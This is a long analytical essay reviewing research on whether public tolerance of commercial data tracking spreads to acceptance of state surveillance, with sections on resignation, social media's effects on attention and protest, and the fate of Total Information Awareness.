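*Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) tries to explain how approval of tracking could spread. It distinguishes sudden, large losses of privacy, called chops, from small ones that carry little immediate risk, called nicks. Its example of a chop is Clearview AI's copying of about three billion photographs from the web, which let police identify strangers by their faces. After the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, Facebook and Twitter demanded that it stop, a kind of reaction that nicks rarely provoke.

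Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner, is a small intrusion on privacy and in most respects well designed. It keeps the face data on the phone, so Apple builds no database that a government could demand. But it also gets people used to having their faces scanned many times a day. Hartzog and colleagues suspect that this makes them more willing to accept systems that identify them to somebody else. They make a similar point about summer camps that use face recognition to send parents photographs of their own children. A parent who likes the service may see no reason why a school shouldn't use face recognition too.

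Another mechanism, described by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, depends on cost. Suppose a town's residents support street cameras only because the police may not add face recognition. Once the cameras are installed and the software costs almost nothing, opponents have to argue against a cheap improvement to equipment the town already owns. This could happen even if nobody's moral views had changed, so a slide towards more surveillance is not in itself evidence of normalisation.

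The direct evidence for a change of attitude is weaker. Hartzog and colleagues cite studies in which people familiar with a technology were more accepting of it, but people who like a technology are more likely to use it in the first place. The article also cites strong sales of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras as a sign that the public was not alarmed, but the buyers own the cameras, and the passers-by had no say. The article itself stresses that a loss of privacy that is small for one person can be large for another.

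Their best historical example is smart glasses. Google Glass met a public backlash after its introduction in 2013, but a decade later new models from other companies attracted "more hype than horror". Habit may explain the difference, but Meta's version also looks like ordinary Ray-Bans, so bystanders may not notice it.

Others make similar predictions about habits that governments create. Sundquist (2023) warns in *Surveillance Normalization* that pandemic testing and tracking could get Americans used to government surveillance unrelated to health, which would especially harm racial minorities, whom the police already watch more closely. Hartzog concludes in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even harmless uses of face recognition can start this process, and that only a ban would prevent it. But a ban on Face ID would be hard to justify without better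 evidence that unlocking a phone with it changes what people will accept from the police.

### Who receives the data, and what for

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity predicts that acceptance of tracking spreads much less from companies to the state. The theory holds that each social setting has norms about how information should flow, and that a flow violates privacy when it breaks those norms. The norms cover whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A patient can properly tell a doctor how much she drinks, but if the doctor tells her employer, the flow breaks a norm even though the information is the same.

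Someone who gives a map app her location has agreed to share it with that company, and she can consistently object if the police receive the same coordinates. She has good reason to object, because an advertiser can pester her or perhaps charge her more, but the state can arrest her, deport her or take her children. She can also delete the app, at least in principle. Other people may reasonably prefer that the state hold their data, because voters can remove a government but not a data broker.

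Norms do change, though, and Nissenbaum's theory allows for this. She gives established norms the benefit of the doubt, then asks whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. This test is a way to decide whether a change is justified, but it doesn't show whether ordinary people make such distinctions or gradually stop making them.

A nationally representative survey of 1,587 Americans suggests that people distinguish between kinds of surveillance. It asked about technologies such as face recognition, DNA collection and biometric monitoring. Respondents were more comfortable with public officials and airlines using invasive technologies to keep people safe than with private companies or non-profits using data for research. When the organisation stayed the same, they strongly preferred less invasive methods. Because the officials were pursuing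 safety and the companies research, the comparison can't show whether it mattered more who used the technology or why. Either way, respondents trusted the state with some intrusions that they would have refused a company, so their tolerance of the state can hardly have spilled over from a greater tolerance of companies.

Polls about government use of AI show a similar pattern. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI. Yet 70 per cent wanted it to play at least a small part in detecting benefit fraud, and 61 per cent in identifying criminal suspects. In a British survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, about nine in ten people saw benefits in police use of face recognition, while 83 per cent worried about public bodies sharing data with private companies to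 train AI. People who fear surveillance in general often approve of a particular use once they hear what it is for. Governments can exploit this by describing the purpose attractively, whether or not companies have tracked people first.

### The same people, asked about both

If tolerance carries over, people who accept company tracking should also accept state tracking. Liu, Lee and Yao (2024), in *Acceptance and self-protection in government, commercial, and interpersonal surveillance contexts*, asked the same questions about both to 356 American internet users recruited in 2021 through a website for small paid tasks. Participants rated seven kinds of monitoring, such as the collection of their location or phone number, from 1 (complete rejection) to 5 (complete acceptance).

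| Who does the monitoring | Average acceptance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Companies | 2.49 |
| Government agencies | 2.41 |
| Other individuals | 2.00 |

The averages for companies and government differ by an amount that could easily be chance, and both are clearly higher than the average for individuals. People may see all large institutions as much the same, which would make it easy for tolerance to spread from companies to the state. But both averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant accepted neither. Similar averages also don't show that the same people accepted both, and a small sample of people who do online tasks for money does not represent the American public well.

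The best predictor of acceptance was a feeling of control over one's personal information online. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on that feeling scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on acceptance of company monitoring and 0.39 higher on acceptance of government monitoring. Privacy settings may give people that feeling, but a Facebook setting does not restrain a government agency. Companies' privacy controls could therefore make people more accepting of state monitoring by making them feel safer than they are, which is a more specific explanation than habit. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and the correlations may instead reflect that some people are confident about everything.

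*The Surveillance Survival Paradox* (Kalmus, Figueiras and Bolin, 2025) compares people born between 1946 and 1953 with people born between 1988 and 1995 in Estonia, Portugal and Sweden. It uses a survey of 3,221 internet users from autumn 2020, along with interviews and group discussions with 71 people the following year. The older participants in Estonia had grown up under Soviet rule and those in Portugal under a right-wing dictatorship that lasted until 1974, while those in Sweden had always lived in a democracy.

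In all three countries, older people were more tolerant of the state monitoring online communication for purposes such as preventing terrorism, while younger people were more tolerant of companies collecting and using their data. If tolerance simply carried over from companies to the state, the younger people, who grew up with online advertising, should have been more tolerant of state monitoring too. They seem to have got used to commercial tracking without extending the same tolerance to governments.

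Within each generation, however, people who tolerated one kind of monitoring were more likely to tolerate the other. That is the best evidence for a link, but people who tolerated state monitoring also tended to be more trusting and obedient towards authorities and other institutions, which could explain both kinds of tolerance. A single survey can't separate the effect of generation from the effect of age. Today's young adults may become more tolerant of state monitoring when they are seventy and more worried about crime.

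Past experience of state surveillance predicted neither attitude. More than half of the older Estonians and Portuguese knew or had heard of someone who had hidden political or religious activities to avoid trouble, compared with 21 per cent of the older Swedes, but this did not make them warier of monitoring today. In the interviews, several Estonians who had suffered most under the Soviet system were the most relaxed. One, who had been banned from leaving the Soviet Union for seven years, thought it pointless to complain that somebody knew his details. Kalmus and colleagues suggest that people who survived a dangerous system find the present one harmless by comparison. Some of the older Portuguese did not regard company tracking as surveillance, because to them the word meant the political police.

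Surveillance can leave lasting distrust. Economists who compared places on either side of East Germany's internal district borders found that, long after reunification, people trusted each other and public institutions less where the Stasi had kept more informers. Such people may distrust the state and still not recognise a phone app as a threat. That would help companies collect data, but it would not mean that people think surveillance is right.

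### Getting used to cameras at home

Surveys measure attitudes at one moment, whereas normalisation is supposed to happen gradually. In 2012 Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues in Helsinki reported an experiment that followed the same people for months. They installed video cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households and recorded how the occupants used computers, phones, televisions and loyalty cards.

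Participants reported annoyance, anxiety and rage, though the researchers found no lasting rise in stress. Most participants adapted by learning where to undress or talk out of reach of the equipment, and these precautions became routine. One household left after six months because of the loss of privacy. The researchers concluded that people can gradually get used to surveillance even while they oppose it.

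Given that conclusion, the families' calm behaviour under the cameras was not good evidence that they approved of them. The experiment is weak evidence on whether acceptance of tracking carries over from companies to the state, because the watchers were researchers who had no power over the participants and had promised to use the recordings for science. The ten households had also volunteered, so they probably included few of the people who would mind most.

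In China, many people encountered a company's social credit system before the state's. The country's social credit system includes government schemes and private ones, such as the score an Alibaba affiliate gives users of its payment app. Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018. About 80 per cent approved of social credit systems and only 1 per cent disapproved. Roughly four in five had used a commercial score, but only 7 per cent knew they were part of a government scheme. Wealthier, better-educated and urban people approved most strongly, and they tended to see the systems as a way to gain benefits and encourage honest dealing.

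Many respondents had therefore formed their opinion of a state project mainly from a company's product that offered them perks, as the acceptance claim predicts. But people in an authoritarian country may hesitate to criticise the government in a survey, and many may have known little about the state's plans. In a later experiment with 750 students, Kostka and two colleagues told some of them how the system could serve repression, and those students' support fell significantly. Emphasising to others that the system kept social order did not raise their support. If a short explanation can shift opinion, much of the approval probably rested on ignorance rather than a settled belief that such surveillance is right.

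### What changed after Snowden

Americans became less accepting of state surveillance in the months after the NSA disclosures of June 2013, which is some evidence against the idea that years of commercial tracking had prepared them to accept it. In a Pew poll taken within days of the first leak, 56 per cent called the NSA's tracking of phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. On a broader question about collecting phone and internet data, approval fell from 50 per cent in July 2013 to 40 per cent in January 2014.

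Party loyalty mattered more than these overall figures suggest. In 2006, when George W. Bush was president, 37 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans found the NSA's monitoring acceptable. In 2013, under Barack Obama, 64 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans did. The two questions described different programmes, but the difference in wording is unlikely to have pushed the parties in opposite directions.

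Later surveys fit the same pattern. In a survey run while Joe Biden was president, Liu and colleagues found that conservatives accepted government monitoring less than company monitoring (2.08 versus 2.25 on the five-point scale), while liberals did not distinguish between the two. Liu and colleagues suggest that conservatives may resist surveillance by a Democratic administration. Pew found that the share of Americans worried about how the government uses their data rose from 64 per cent in 2019 to 71 per cent in 2023, and Republicans accounted for most of the increase. Those years included the pandemic measures that Sundquist expected to make people more accepting of surveillance.

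Acceptance of state surveillance therefore depends heavily on who is in charge, as the theory of contextual integrity predicts, because a change of government changes who receives the data. Acceptance also shifts within a few years, too quickly for gradual habituation to advertising to explain.

Some people also changed their behaviour. *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (Dencik and Cable, 2017) summarises studies that found fewer Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms and fewer views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism after the Snowden leaks. People who felt comfortable with surveillance would have had little reason to avoid these topics. But the studies measured total traffic, so they can't show how many people became more cautious or what those people thought of surveillance.

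### Resignation

In 2015 Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper of the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,500 adult American internet users. They were testing the advertising industry's usual explanation for why people keep using services that track them, which is that people willingly trade data for benefits. Only a small minority thought it fair for a company to collect information about them without their knowledge in exchange for a discount. But 58 per cent agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers learned about them and that they had come to accept having little control.

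Draper and Turow later called this condition digital resignation, and they argue that companies encourage it. A firm may apologise reassuringly after a scandal and change little, write its terms in legal jargon, or call a document a "privacy policy" when it lists the ways the firm will share people's data. They see resignation as a sensible reaction to circumstances that the companies largely created. The survey data support the claim that resignation is sensible better than the claim that companies largely created the circumstances, since people might also feel powerless simply because the technology is complicated.

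Dencik and Cable found something similar when people in Britain discussed state surveillance. In 2015 they held ten focus groups with a total of 52 people, chosen for variety in income, age and ethnicity, and interviewed eleven political activists. Few focus group participants knew much about Edward Snowden's leaks, and some confused him with Chelsea Manning or Julian Assange. Many felt uneasy about mass data collection but also thought that terrorism might justify it. One young man expressed the general mood: "It's just going to happen. Get used to it, I guess."

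The researchers argue that people worry about surveillance but cannot picture a society organised without it, so they settle for small precautions. They call this surveillance realism, adapting the critic Mark Fisher's term "capitalist realism" for the sense that no alternative to capitalism is imaginable. Some participants adjusted their Facebook settings. A young Muslim woman said she had been afraid to search for ISIS when it was in the news. Activists, who had more reason than most to expect police attention, often said they had nothing to hide or left the subject to digital-rights specialists.

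Participants in these conversations moved from tracking by companies to tracking by the state, and then by employers and friends. One woman listed phone calls, travel-card journeys and bank payments as a single body of tracking that it was now too late to resist. Participants understood advertising best because they could see the results, while few knew what the government might do with the data. This suggests how commercial tracking could influence attitudes to state tracking without making anyone approve of it. People who believe that companies already know everything may feel they have little privacy left to lose to the government. They would be wrong, because a record in a company's files does much more harm once an immigration officer can search it.

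A sample this small can't show how common surveillance realism is, and the participants' resignation may have come from the scale of the state programmes as much as from any experience with companies. Ethnic minorities and people who knew someone the authorities had watched were also less resigned and expressed more definite objections, so the calm of people who expect no trouble from the police can't be assumed to represent the whole public.

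### How resignation can do the work of consent

A government that buys location data needs people to keep using the apps that produce it, and it needs legislators to believe that few votes depend on the subject. People who are resigned to tracking meet both conditions as well as people who like it. Officials can also cite the hundreds of millions of people using tracked phones as evidence that the public doesn't mind, and the US government argued along these lines in Chatrie.

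People who are resigned to tracking behave differently from people who consent to it once refusing becomes easy. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Industry estimates of how many people agreed varied widely, but most were below half. Many of those who refused had used the same apps for years, so it would have been a mistake to take that use as approval of tracking.

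The difference between consent and resignation also affects whether the system is legitimate. Consent can justify an intrusion, at least if people know what they are agreeing to. Dencik and Cable argue that resignation can't, because people who know little about surveillance and feel unable to change it have not meaningfully authorised it. Reformers facing a resigned public therefore have less need to convince people that surveillance is bad, which many already believe, and more need to show that it can be stopped.

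Liu and colleagues found no relation, across their whole sample, between how far people accepted surveillance and how much they did to protect themselves from it. Among people who felt little control over their information, greater acceptance went with less self-protection, while among those who felt in control, it went with more. The researchers suggest that acceptance may be forced in the first group and voluntary in the second. They noticed this pattern only after their planned analysis, so a new study needs to confirm it, but it suggests that a single question about acceptance can combine two very different attitudes in one figure.

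### Following people over time

Of these studies, only the Helsinki experiment followed the same people while they got used to surveillance, and it did not involve companies or the state. Pew's polls measure changes in national opinion, but not how tracking changed any individual's opinion. The Estonian, Portuguese and Swedish data come from a single survey, and Liu and colleagues also relied on a single survey. The experiments on common behaviour establish cause, but they concern short-term changes in moral judgment. These changes may not last, as the surveys taken around the Riley ruling suggest.

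None of this research varied how much commercial tracking people experienced and then measured what they would accept from the government. Researchers could test this by giving some volunteers phones and browsers that block tracking for a year, leaving others with ordinary ones, and asking both groups before and afterwards whether police should be able to buy location histories. If accepting tracking by companies leads people to accept it from the state, the volunteers with less tracking should become less willing to allow these purchases. But they would have to notice the difference, and most tracking is invisible.

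Apple's new tracking prompt offered an easier way to study this, because it appeared on iPhones but not on Android phones. A survey that followed both groups of users from 2020 could have compared how their attitudes to government surveillance changed. The prompt might have made some people more alert to tracking of every kind, and made others feel more in control and so, if the pattern that Liu and colleagues found is causal, more comfortable with government surveillance.

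Even a well-run year-long experiment would leave the larger historical claim partly untested. Someone who has used a tracked phone since childhood may have absorbed habits that a year without tracking wouldn't undo, and researchers can't randomly assign people to live without tracking for twenty-five years. Comparing countries where commercial tracking spread early with those where it spread late would help, but these countries also differ in wealth, policing and trust in government.

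## Has social media weakened the attention and community that resistance needs?

People can dislike surveillance and still do little about it. Stopping a new police system usually takes a group, because someone has to notice the plan, explain it to others and bring enough of them to a council meeting to worry the council. Some critics argue that social media has damaged this ability, so governments meet less opposition even if nobody has come to like being watched. Their argument has three steps:

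1. Companies design feeds to hold users for as long as possible, which scatters people's attention.
2. People with scattered attention and fewer shared ties have a weaker common life.
3. People with a weaker common life resist the state less.

Experiments give modest support to the claim that social media has weakened attention. The evidence on community is mixed, and the best evidence on protest, which comes from Russia, suggests that social media increased it.

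### Arendt, Putnam and the contact-tracing apps

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, argued that political power comes from people acting together, so tyrants try to keep their subjects apart. She distinguished isolation from loneliness. An isolated person can't act with others in politics but may still have work, friends and a family, whereas a lonely person feels abandoned by everyone. She thought ordinary tyranny needed only isolation, but totalitarian rule grew out of loneliness.

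Arendt called isolation the "most fertile ground" for terror, but she also thought terror always produced isolation. Surveillance makes people wary of one another, as the Stasi's informers did. So in a country with heavy surveillance and weak community, the surveillance may have come first.

Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, collected much of the evidence that community life has declined. In *Bowling Alone* (2000) he showed that Americans had been leaving clubs, parent-teacher associations and local committees for decades. The share who had been to a public meeting on town or school affairs in the past year fell from 22 per cent in 1973 to 13 per cent in 1993. Facebook opened in 2004, so it can't have started this decline. Putnam mainly blamed television and the passing of an unusually civic-minded generation. Television is a precedent for social media, though, because broadcasters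 also made their money by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers.

Zuboff wrote in 2022 of the "desocialization of society", using pandemic contact tracing as her example rather than social media feeds. Apple and Google offered governments a system in which phones exchanged anonymous codes and no central server held a list of who had met whom. She argues that the companies presented themselves as protecting individuals from the state, and so moved people's trust from society to "the system". In her account, each phone's owner is connected to the system but to nobody else in it, and mistakes this isolation for privacy. She also draws on Arendt's argument that people have rights only while they belong to a community willing to guarantee them. The Nazis, for example, stripped Jews of legal status before murdering them.

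The contact-tracing example fits badly with the idea that isolation helps the state watch people, because the two companies were keeping data from governments. Zuboff's wider point is stronger, because few people can defend a right alone.

### Attention and data

Zuboff objects to the phrase "attention economy" because she thinks it encourages people to believe that they control what companies learn about them by controlling what they look at. Someone who deletes every social media account and regains perfect concentration may still appear in a data broker's files because of a weather app, so the argument about attention could explain only part of surveillance.

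Companies that run feeds still benefit from holding people's attention, because more time on the feed gives them more behaviour to record. The company behind a weather app doesn't have this reason to keep people scrolling. Attention also matters for resistance, because people can't oppose a system they have never noticed.

### Social media as the first encounter with AI

The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit founded in 2018, presents social media feeds as a warning about AI. Its co-founders include Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin, who is credited with inventing infinite scroll. In March 2023 they gave a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma* and published a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The essay called social media "the first contact between A.I. and humanity" and said that humanity had lost.

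The AI Harris and Raskin meant was simple by today's standards. It predicted which posts a user would click on, watch or share, and put those at the top. They argue that even this did great damage, because companies competing for attention released it before anyone understood its effects. By the time the harm was obvious, newspapers, political parties and small businesses depended on the feeds, which made the feeds hard to regulate. They expected chatbots to follow the same course.

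"First" is debatable, because lenders were scoring borrowers with statistical models decades earlier, and Google was predicting ad clicks before Facebook had a feed. But feeds were probably the first such systems that billions of people used every day. The prediction about chatbots has some support. In an essay for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, Zuboff notes that Google and OpenAI have both announced moves into personalised advertising in their AI products, so part of the social networks' business model has carried over.

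However, social media also seems to have made people warier. The EU did not adopt rules on how large platforms recommend content until 2022, sixteen years after Facebook introduced its News Feed, but it proposed its AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Experience with social media may have taught many people the suspicion of AI that Pew found among Americans in 2025.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

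The best experiment on attention, *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), tested the loss of all mobile internet, not just social media feeds. Its 467 participants agreed to install an app that blocked internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use the internet on a computer. One group had the block for the first two weeks and the other for the next two, so each group served as a comparison for the other.

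Castelo and colleagues measured attention with a computer task in which pictures fade into one another and participants respond to some and ignore others. Scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations after the block. They compare this small effect to being ten years younger, or to about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The group still waiting for its block did not improve, so practice at the task doesn't explain the gain.

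Most participants could not keep the block on. Only 266 set up the app, and only 119 used it for at least ten of the fourteen days. Yet attention improved almost as much among everyone who completed the surveys as among those who complied (0.26). Partial blocking may have helped too, or people who had signed up to use their phones less may have tried harder on the test. The block also removed email, maps, games and news, so the result can't show how much of the distraction came from feeds.

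Frequent interruption may matter more for attention than total hours on a phone. *Smartphone Use During School Hours and Association With Cognitive Control in Youths*, a 2026 study, found that participants picked up their phones 64 times on average during the school day. Those who did so more often had weaker cognitive control, but total time on the phone was not detectably related to it. This is weak evidence, because the analysis included only about thirty young people and the study was not an experiment. Distractible teenagers may reach for their phones more. Studies of whether a phone distracts people just by lying on the desk have had inconsistent results, according to *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam*.

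The people in these studies watched pictures on a screen, which takes a different skill from following a political story. Good concentration also doesn't guarantee an interest in politics, and someone who concentrates poorly may still follow one cause for years. At least one government, however, acts as if political attention can be diverted. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of them change the subject, often to something cheerful, rather than argue with critics. This shows what officials believe about distraction, but not whether the posts work.

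### What people did after leaving Facebook

If feeds replace time with other people, people who leave them should see more of their friends. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested this by paying Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They recruited 2,743 people and randomly split those willing to leave for less than $102 into a group paid to leave and a group that carried on as usual. More than 90 per cent of those paid to leave complied.

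Leaving Facebook freed up an hour a day. People reported spending more time with friends and family, and also more time watching television alone. Their views on policy became less polarised, with an overall polarisation index falling 0.16 standard deviations, and they were slightly happier. But they also knew less about the news and paid less attention to politics. Turnout and willingness to click on links supporting political causes did not detectably change. This is a mixed result for organising against surveillance, because people who left had more company but were less likely to hear about the problem.

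In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues describe a larger experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the election. They report that staying off either platform for six weeks reduced political participation, mainly online, but had close to zero effect on turnout, hostility between parties or whether people thought the election was legitimate.

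Participants in the 2020 experiment could also let the researchers track their app use, which was more reliable than asking them about it. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people moved most of their Facebook time and all of their Instagram time to other apps on their phones. Giving up one platform therefore did little for their offline lives. The pandemic may be part of the reason, since there were fewer places to meet friends in autumn 2020 than in autumn 2018.

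Someone who quits Facebook on their own still lives among people who use it, so these experiments can't show what would have happened to a town where nobody had joined. Comparisons between places with faster and slower internet come closer to showing this. In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*, Andrea Geraci and colleagues (2022) used the fact that British connections slow down with distance from a node of the old telephone network, which was not designed for the internet. They found that fast internet reduced people's involvement in civic and political organisations.

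This is the firmest support for the claim that going online weakened community life, though it concerns the internet as a whole rather than social media specifically. Research in Italy suggests the effect may not last. In *Politics 2.0*, Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and Francesco Sobbrio (2018) found that broadband lowered turnout in parliamentary elections until 2008. But it also encouraged local protest groups to form online, and turnout largely recovered once those groups joined to form a new party, the Five Star Movement.

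### Feeds and hostility between parties

Hostility between parties makes it harder to oppose surveillance, because Americans tend to object to it less when their own party is in office. A coalition that could restrain every administration would need members from both parties, and social media feeds make one less likely if they lead each party's supporters to detest the other's.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rankings that both rewarded engagement and tailored results to the reader increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme material. The effects have been smaller on real platforms. Meta's 2020 experiments, which replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one or showed people less from like-minded sources, had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

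In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rearrange what people saw, so they did not need a platform's permission. Their 9,386 participants used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers for about six months around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned them to an ordinary feed or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties, moving insulting posts down or adding news from reliable sources.

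Taken together, the alternative feeds reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the new feeds undid roughly two and a half years of the trend. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge, well-being or empathy with the other side. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that this biased the results.

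Removing an algorithm may also fail to undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative positions. Of those who switched, 25 per cent thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change people's views.

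Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to people following conservative activists the algorithm recommended, then continuing to follow them after it was turned off. This may explain why Meta's experiments found so little, since most of their participants had already spent years with a ranked feed. But turning the algorithm on or off did not affect hostility between parties, so the experiment is better evidence that feeds change which issues people care about than that they destroy common ground.

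The same experiment found that X's algorithm shows users fewer posts from traditional news organisations. Newspapers and specialist reporters revealed much of what the public knows about government surveillance, including the NSA's programmes. An algorithm that shows people less of this reporting could make them less likely to learn what there is to resist, although nobody has tested whether X's algorithm had this effect.

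### Protest in Russian cities

In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) found that places in Russia with more users of VK, the country's main social network, saw more protest during the wave of demonstrations that followed the disputed parliamentary election of December 2011. This is evidence against the idea that social media makes people less able to resist the state.

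Cities with many young, educated people probably have both more VK users and more protesters, so the researchers looked for differences in VK use that arose by chance. Pavel Durov, a graduate of St Petersburg State University, launched VK in 2006, and many early users were students there who then invited friends from home. Cities that happened to send students to the university in Durov's years therefore tended to adopt VK earlier than cities that sent them a few years before or after. Where this led to 10 per cent more VK users, the probability of a protest was 4.6 per cent higher and the number of protesters 19 per cent higher.

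VK helped people who already objected to the government find one another and agree on a time and place to protest, which in Arendt's terms made them less isolated. It does not seem to have turned people against the government, since support was, if anything, higher where more people used the network. Cities where users were divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, which also suggests that having everyone on the same network mattered.

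VK also became useful to the police. In 2014 Durov said the Russian security service had demanded personal data on the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups on the network. He said he had refused, and he left the company and the country. Russian courts have since convicted people over their posts on VK. The network had helped protesters find each other, but it had also recorded who they were. A commercial system that keeps such records can weaken resistance more directly than one that distracts people, and it can affect even those who are paying close attention.

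### Movements that form fast

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who observed protests in Cairo, Istanbul and New York, argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that social media helps crowds gather quickly, but that this speed leaves movements less prepared for what follows. The Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who boycotted the city's buses in 1955 and 1956 had to run a large carpool for more than a year. That tedious work taught the organisers to make decisions together and trust one another. A movement that fills a square within days has not had that practice. When the government changes tactics, the protesters often have no accepted way to choose a new tactic or appoint negotiators, a problem Tufekci calls "tactical freeze".

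A government can therefore learn less from a large march than it used to. In 1963, organisers needed months to bring a quarter of a million people to Washington, so politicians could infer that they were capable of much more. Politicians can't infer the same from a march that began with a Facebook page.

The record of protest movements since 2010 is consistent with social media having weakened resistance. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time since 2010. Chenoweth names reliance on digital organising as one possible cause. But governments had also become better at dividing and suppressing movements, and recent campaigns had been smaller at their peak, so we can't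 tell from these figures how much social media contributed.

Hong Kong's 2019 protests only partly fit Tufekci's account. The protesters had no formal leaders, but they voted on tactics in online forums and Telegram groups and kept going for months. Many covered their faces and bought train tickets with cash so that their travel cards would not record the journey. Their allies then won control of 17 of the 18 district councils. A pandemic and a sweeping national security law ended the movement, and might have ended a better organised one too.

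The third step also has a problem that predates the internet, which is that strong communities don't always produce resistance. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2017) found that in the 1920s and early 1930s, people joined the Nazi Party faster in German towns with more clubs, such as choirs, bowling clubs and animal breeders' societies. Club members recruited one another. The link was weaker in regions with more stable governments, which suggests that whether strong communities protect freedom depends on the politics around them.

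Zuboff makes the largest claim, linking social media to a worldwide rise in autocracy. She points out that the share of the world's people living in autocracies rose from 48 to 68 per cent between 2010 and 2020, as Facebook spread, and calls disinformation on social media a key mechanism. But most of that rise came when the Swedish institute behind the figures reclassified India, which has about 18 per cent of the world's population, as an autocracy. Facebook and WhatsApp are very popular in India and may have contributed to its democratic decline, but one country's decline is much weaker evidence than a worldwide trend would be.

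### From weaker community to accepting surveillance

A weaker community could explain why people fail to stop surveillance, but not why they accept it. The limited evidence available suggests that people who trust others less are also less willing to be tracked. In Estonia, Portugal and Sweden, people who tolerated state monitoring tended to trust institutions more. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that only 26 of 56 states and territories had launched an app using the Apple and Google contact-tracing system, as Zuboff reports. The office named lack of trust in health authorities and technology companies as a major obstacle. People who stayed away from these apps were refusing to be tracked, though in this case refusing took no effort.

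Close communities may also want surveillance. American housing associations pay for Flock's number-plate cameras, presumably because neighbours who know one another want to identify outsiders who drive through.

The generation that grew up with social media feeds still cares about privacy. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation surveyed more than five thousand people aged 16 to 24 in Hungary, France, Poland, Germany and the United States about ten human rights. According to Zuboff, 88.8 per cent ranked privacy as the most important. That figure is surprisingly high for a list that included free elections and equality before the law, and it may instead be the share who called privacy important. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that constant exposure to feeds has made young people indifferent to privacy.

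Some resistance doesn't need a crowd. Okello Chatrie's challenge to the police search of Google's location records needed a defendant, lawyers and a court. Passing new laws does need a crowd, because legislators respond to organised pressure. In 2024 the House passed a ban on government agencies buying data without a court order, and the Senate let it die without much public protest. Stronger associations and less distracted voters might have made that harder, but many Americans had never heard of the data trade, and others thought objecting was futile. No study has separated the effect of social media from the effects of secrecy and resignation.

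## Have tolerated systems been undone once people objected?

Many people put up with surveillance because they think nobody can stop it. Over the past twenty-five years campaigners, courts and legislators have tried to stop particular systems, sometimes successfully. If tolerating tracking made state surveillance hard to undo, these successes should be rare, or the systems should soon return in another form. Whether the records are deleted also matters, because an agency that loses a programme but keeps its files can easily start again.

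### Total Information Awareness

After the September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a project called Total Information Awareness (TIA). It aimed to find terrorists by searching credit card, medical, travel, police and other records, according to IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA*. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, ran the office in charge. The project became widely known in late 2002 and caused an outcry. The Pentagon changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the name, but the outcry continued.

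In September 2003 Congress removed the programme's funding and closed Poindexter's former office, according to Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003). But the legislation still let agencies use TIA's tools for foreign intelligence, as Mark noted in *Congress Kills TIA Program* (2003). Five months later the Associated Press (2004) found that some of the projects had moved to intelligence offices. Congress had also kept a similar $64 million research programme that employed some of the same researchers. Steven Aftergood, who tracked intelligence agencies for the Federation of American Scientists, said the whole thing "looks like a shell game".

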